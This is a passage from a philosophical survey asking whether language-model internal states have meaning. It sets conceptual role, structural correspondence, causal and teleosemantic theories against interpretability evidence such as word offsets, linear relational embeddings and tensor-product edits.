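Piantadosi and Hill reply that reference does not determine meaning. "Perpetual motion machine" refers to nothing and still makes sense. People who know the term "postage stamp" have not considered every possible stamp, such as one made of clear glass or one too small to see. These would all be stamps because, roughly, people pay for them and attach them to letters to have the letters delivered. When credit cards changed what counts as payment, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them. The octopus lacks part of the role of "coconut", such as the fruit's appearance, much as people once lacked the part of the role of "water" that involves hydrogen and oxygen.

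If meaning consists of relations among internal states, researchers should measure those relations. Piantadosi and Hill cite the geometry of word analogies as evidence of meaning. Composition matters even more, because combining correctly with other symbols is part of having a meaning. They argue that a symbol AND means conjunction only if it combines with TRUE and FALSE in the right way.

However, a state's role is what it does, so an offset that only a researcher computes is not part of a word's role. Entailment is better evidence. A model that infers "car" from "red car" but not "thief" from "alleged thief" treats the two adjectives as their roles require. Lake and Baroni's "fep" is the clearest case, because the word's entire role is to triple the color that precedes it.

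In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that none of this gives a model's words a meaning, because meaning requires a speaker's intentions. Suppose Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat and assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita said something false. If so, her intention helps determine what "bat" means, and they argue that language models have no such intentions.

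Their objection to conceptual roles uses an AND gate, an electronic part whose output is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, the same pattern that logic assigns to "and". But 1 and 0 could be high and low voltage, or bright and dim, and an electrical panel does not express conjunction. The pattern amounts to conjunction only if the inputs are already propositions, which can be true or false. The objection can be extended, because the same gate computes "and" if high voltage means "true" but "or" if high voltage means "false". In the second case, the output is false only when both inputs are false.

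A defender can answer that "and" has its role only as part of a larger system. In a language model, it combines with states that have their own roles, and the more relations a system contains, the fewer electrical panels will match its structure. But the permutation argument shows that no amount of internal structure rules out every reinterpretation. Piantadosi and Hill can avoid this problem because they count reference as one optional aspect of a concept's role. The role then includes links to the world, and the theory needs an account of those links.

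The argument from intentions depends on a weaker premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whichever sense the word has. This is true of the embedding that enters the model. But Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that it is not true of the hidden states, which depend on context.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also require fairly little for a system to have intentions. On their account, an implicit intention is a connection from an internal representation to behavior, and the representation must have parts that correspond to things and vary with those things' properties. Whether a model has such intentions therefore depends on what its vectors represent, which researchers can investigate by editing the vectors.

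Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the vectors capture only statistics about tokens. Their thought experiment involves a language with the same sentences as English, in the same proportions, but with very different meanings. A model trained on it would plausibly learn the same weights, so the weights do not depend on what the sentences mean. Anyone who thinks content depends on history can accept this, because on that view two models with the same weights could have different contents.

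Other doubts concern the theory itself. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) objects that conceptual roles in people involve nonlinguistic representations that exist before language, and that a text-trained model lacks these. It allows, however, that a model may develop internal states that track the world. Millière and Buckner raise the problem that if a concept's meaning is its place in the whole network of concepts, any change to the network could change every meaning, so no part has a stable, word-like meaning to carry from one sentence to another. A defender could restrict the role to a part's rule of combination, which works for "and" and "fep" but leaves out nearly all of the meaning of "hedgehog".

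### Structure that matches the world

Anders Søgaard answers the octopus argument differently. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye summarize his view, language models represent meanings because the arrangement of their vectors is nearly the same across languages and nearly matches that of perceptual and physical spaces. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou, Søgaard and others compared the vectors for color words in three language models with a three-dimensional map of the colors. Similar colors tended to have similar vectors, to a modest but statistically significant degree.

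An irregular map of many colors might fit the real colors in only one way, and its structure would then determine which vector goes with which color. The analogy square has eight symmetries, so its structure leaves eight possible matches.

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams (2025) objects that structural matches are too easy to find. Distances between states of a frog's brain might, by chance, match distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy, but the frog would not be representing asteroids. The problem also arises in practice. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, discuss reports that the internal geometries of different AI models become more alike as the models grow. But larger models also offer more opportunities for accidental matches, and many of the reported similarities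 disappeared when other researchers controlled for this.

Williams therefore requires that a system exploit the match, meaning that its processing responds to the internal relation and its success depends on how closely that relation matches the thing represented. Neurons may differ slightly in color, but presumably nothing in the brain responds to the difference, so the difference represents nothing. The frog's brain might respond to distances between its own states, but their match with the asteroids does not help the frog catch flies.

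The second condition is difficult for models trained on text because there is always a rival explanation. The vectors for colors may resemble real colors only because people's use of color words resembles them, and the model may exploit only that use.

Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, likewise holds that a relation between vectors represents something only where an operation exploits it. Transformers move information between words using attention, which takes dot products between the words' vectors. This gives later steps access to information that was implicit in the distances between vectors. Recurrent networks have no such operation. Mallory also argues that a single model can use several formats. Some tokens get arbitrary labels with no meaningful structure, while directions and distances can each carry content. Researchers therefore have to determine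 separately for each signature whether a network exploits its structure.

Take word offsets first. Skip-gram never subtracts one word's vector from another's, so it does not respond to the offset as a relation between two words. It does respond to where a word lies along the offset. Let r be the offset from "man" to "woman", w the vector for any word and c the vector for a possible neighbor. Then

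(w + r) · c = w · c + r · c

Adding r to any word's vector changes its score with a given neighbor, such as "she", by the same amount, so the direction of r satisfies the first condition. But skip-gram succeeds by predicting neighbors, so r only has to match a difference in how people use words. An offset between British and American spellings would help prediction in the same way. Skip-gram's success therefore supports, at most, the claim that r has content about word use.

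Language models may use offsets more directly. Williams describes a 2024 experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who gave models the capital of France as an example and then asked for the capital of Poland. In certain layers, the models added a vector that changed the output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while a model was processing other prompts, it changed "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". This intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, but it failed less often for other relations, such as past tenses. The results show that the model computes with the vector, but the vector may only specify that the output should be a capital, while the model's internal state for the country determines which one. The constant and the matrix of a linear relational embedding (LRE) seem to have these same two roles.

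LREs meet the first condition fairly well, since edits based on them changed GPT-J's answers. For the second, Williams proposes comparing the two explanations experimentally. "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". Researchers could shift a model's vectors toward the true pairing of countries and capitals, then toward the pairing by co-occurrence, and see which shift improves its performance more.

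In 2023, Chen and colleagues did part of this with latitude and longitude. When they pushed two models' internal states for cities away from the correct coordinates, the models became much worse at naming the city's country. Pushing the states toward the correct coordinates helped only slightly. Chen and colleagues did not test the rival explanation. If it were right, we would expect LREs to work best for names that often occur together, as Merullo and colleagues found.

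The edits to tensor product representations (TPRs) in GPT-OSS-20b are the best evidence of exploitation. Moving "polite" from the object to the subject in these representations made the model respond as if it had been given a different sentence, so its success depends on the match between its states and the sentence's structure. But the states match the sentence, not the events it describes. The model could put "The economists stopped the tourists" into the present tense just as well if "economists" meant something else. The edits therefore support content such as "this word is in the subject", but not content about economists.

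Arithmetic might be an exception, because the right answer depends on facts about numbers, and edits to the digits did work. But arithmetic was also the only task on which the formula failed to predict withheld pairs, so the task with the best evidence for content beyond the text also has the weakest evidence for separate parts.

Millière and Buckner consider the Othello model a clear example of exploited structure. When researchers flipped a square in the model's internal record of the board, the model predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. Whether models trained on ordinary text do anything similar is more controversial. Text doesn't determine the facts it describes in the way that a list of Othello moves determines the position of every piece. For example, a collection of texts about Australia can be wrong about its capital.

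### Causes and functions

On a causal theory, internal structure is largely irrelevant to reference. A name refers to Aristotle because a chain of uses leads back to him. In an example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye take from Mandelkern and Linzen, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which Gödel actually proved. She knows nothing else about Peano, but when she repeats the claim, she says something false about him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model can refer to Peano in the same way, by picking up his name from people who use it to refer to him.

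Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. Millière and Buckner list several philosophers who think models can refer without this intention, including Pepp, who holds that mechanical repetition is enough. Even if they are right, the argument from borrowed names gives meaning to the words a model prints, not to the parts of its hidden states. It would apply equally to a model whose vectors had no compositional structure.

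A causal theory of what internal states represent has trouble explaining how a state can be wrong. If a horse seen in poor light activates the same state as a dog, it is unclear why the state represents dogs instead of dogs-or-badly-lit-horses. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and Landau and Keren point out that similarity between two models' geometries cannot solve it.

Teleosemantics solves the problem of misrepresentation by appealing to function. It holds that a state represents what it has the function of tracking or helping the system deal with. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) gives the example of cats, which represent birds because cats that could do so ate well and had more kittens. If a state's function is to track dogs, it is in error when it responds to a badly lit horse.

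In a famous objection to the classical theory, lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact physical copy of a person. This "Swampman" has no evolutionary history, so the theory implies that its states would have no content. The philosopher Nicholas Shea replies that its states would begin to acquire content once Swampman started learning from feedback. This reply is useful for networks because they also have no evolutionary history but undergo a great deal of training.

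What a network's states represent then depends on what training rewards. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. "Warsaw" remains the most likely next word, so a model that answers "Warsaw" succeeds if its function is to predict text but fails if its function is to answer accurately. According to Williams, training on text gives a model the function of predicting text, because it rewards likely falsehoods as much as likely truths. Further training on human ratings can give it the function of answering accurately.

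Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, also think that training for accuracy can give internal states content about the world. The states must carry information about the world, which they can get indirectly through human writing, and training must have selected them because carrying that information helped. A camera or robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for such content. A model that receives images may still represent only patterns of pixels.

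*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, disputes the claim about ratings. It argues that training on text produces representations of co-occurrence statistics, and that further training redirects them toward human beliefs. If every rater thought Sydney was Australia's capital, training would reward "Sydney". One can reply that raters often check their facts, so the truth helps explain which answers they reward. The objection is also weaker when the reward depends on whether a program runs or a proof passes an automatic check, since no rater's belief then affects the reward.

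Some philosophers place similar limits on what a language model as a whole represents. Klein's *What do Language Models Model?* (2025) argues that language models are models of the texts they learned from. Ruyant's *What do Large Language Models Represent?* argues that they represent a class of appropriate texts defined by the models' makers. By contrast, Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that language models meet key conditions of informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic theories.

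On a functional theory, composition can extend content to new cases, but it cannot give a part its first content. Presumably no network has ever been rewarded for processing "The hedgehog audited the lighthouse", so a state for the whole sentence has no history of selection. The state can still get content from its parts if it consists of parts that training selected in other sentences.

Reuse also narrows down what a part is about. Suppose one part of the state for "France" helps a model answer questions about the country's capital, currency and neighbors. Whatever training selected the part for must be relevant to all three kinds of question. This rules out the part being about "word that often precedes Paris", but it could still be about the word "France" rather than the country.

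Separate parts also make errors easier to trace. Millière and Buckner describe a test for a model that follows a singular subject with a plural verb. If a probe decodes "plural" from the hidden state, researchers change only the part that encodes the subject's number to "singular". If the verb becomes correct, the model had probably misrepresented that number. Researchers could do the same with a TPR by reading the filler in the subject role and replacing it if it is wrong.

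### Parts that match no human word

A part could have stable content that no human word expresses. Cappelen and Dever, in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, imagine asking an AI system why people in a community are dying younger. The system searches medical records, weather, traffic and much else, and identifies a real factor that cuts across categories such as disease and violence and that people have no word for.

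When a system prints the English sentence "Lucie is high risk", this does not guarantee that the output's content is that Lucie is high risk. Cappelen and Dever suggest that a language model's sentences could even express constraints on probabilities, which are neither true nor false. They also think that the facts that determine a model's contents might differ from those that determine human meanings, but that not just any facts will do. Someone who says that a pet rock means "It's snowing" because of where its quartz crystals are still has to explain how the crystals could determine a content.

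Compositional structure is compatible with such contents. Suppose a network adds the same part to its vectors for "December", "Norway" and "cocoa". A researcher might label the part "cold". If the part instead tracks how wintry the surrounding text tends to be, it will be missing from the vector for "liquid nitrogen" and present in the one for "Christmas in Sydney". The part is stable and reusable, and tests that left out cases like these two would confirm the wrong label. Methods like DISCOVER are especially prone to this mistake because researchers supply the fillers and roles in human terms.

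Cappelen and Dever describe two ways of dealing with a system whose contents differ from ours. The first, bridging, is to find a human content that is close enough. "I am in pain" does not mean exactly what "ouch" expresses, but it helps someone who only understands reports. Labels such as "cold" are bridges. The second, integration, is to adopt the system's own content, for example by introducing the word "gloobish" for whatever the system is classifying. Defining "gloobish" as "whatever makes the red light flash" is easy but teaches people nothing about the category. For their word to mean the category itself, they would need to know how the system's contents are determined.

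Theories differ on how alien a network's contents are likely to be. Coelho Mollo and Millière suspect that networks could acquire partly or fully alien contents, even from human text, because the pressures of training are so unlike those on people. On Piantadosi and Hill's view, the contents should be fairly familiar, because the relations among a model's states resemble those among human concepts, and the resemblance has grown as models have improved.

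The table shows how each signature counts as evidence if the theory in that row is correct. "Sufficient" means the signature alone would show that a part has a meaning, and "supporting" means it would be evidence of meaning but not enough to establish it.

| Theory | Parallel word offsets | LREs | Success on new combinations | TPR edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual role | Supporting, if the network uses them | Supporting | Sufficient for words like "fep", otherwise supporting | Supporting |
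| Matching structure alone | Sufficient, if they match relations in the world | Sufficient, on the same condition | Irrelevant | Sufficient for content about sentences |
| Matching structure that the network exploits | Supporting, for content about word use | Supporting | Supporting | Sufficient for content about words and their positions |
| Causal history | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
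| Function acquired in training | Supporting, for content about word use | Supporting | Supporting | Supporting |
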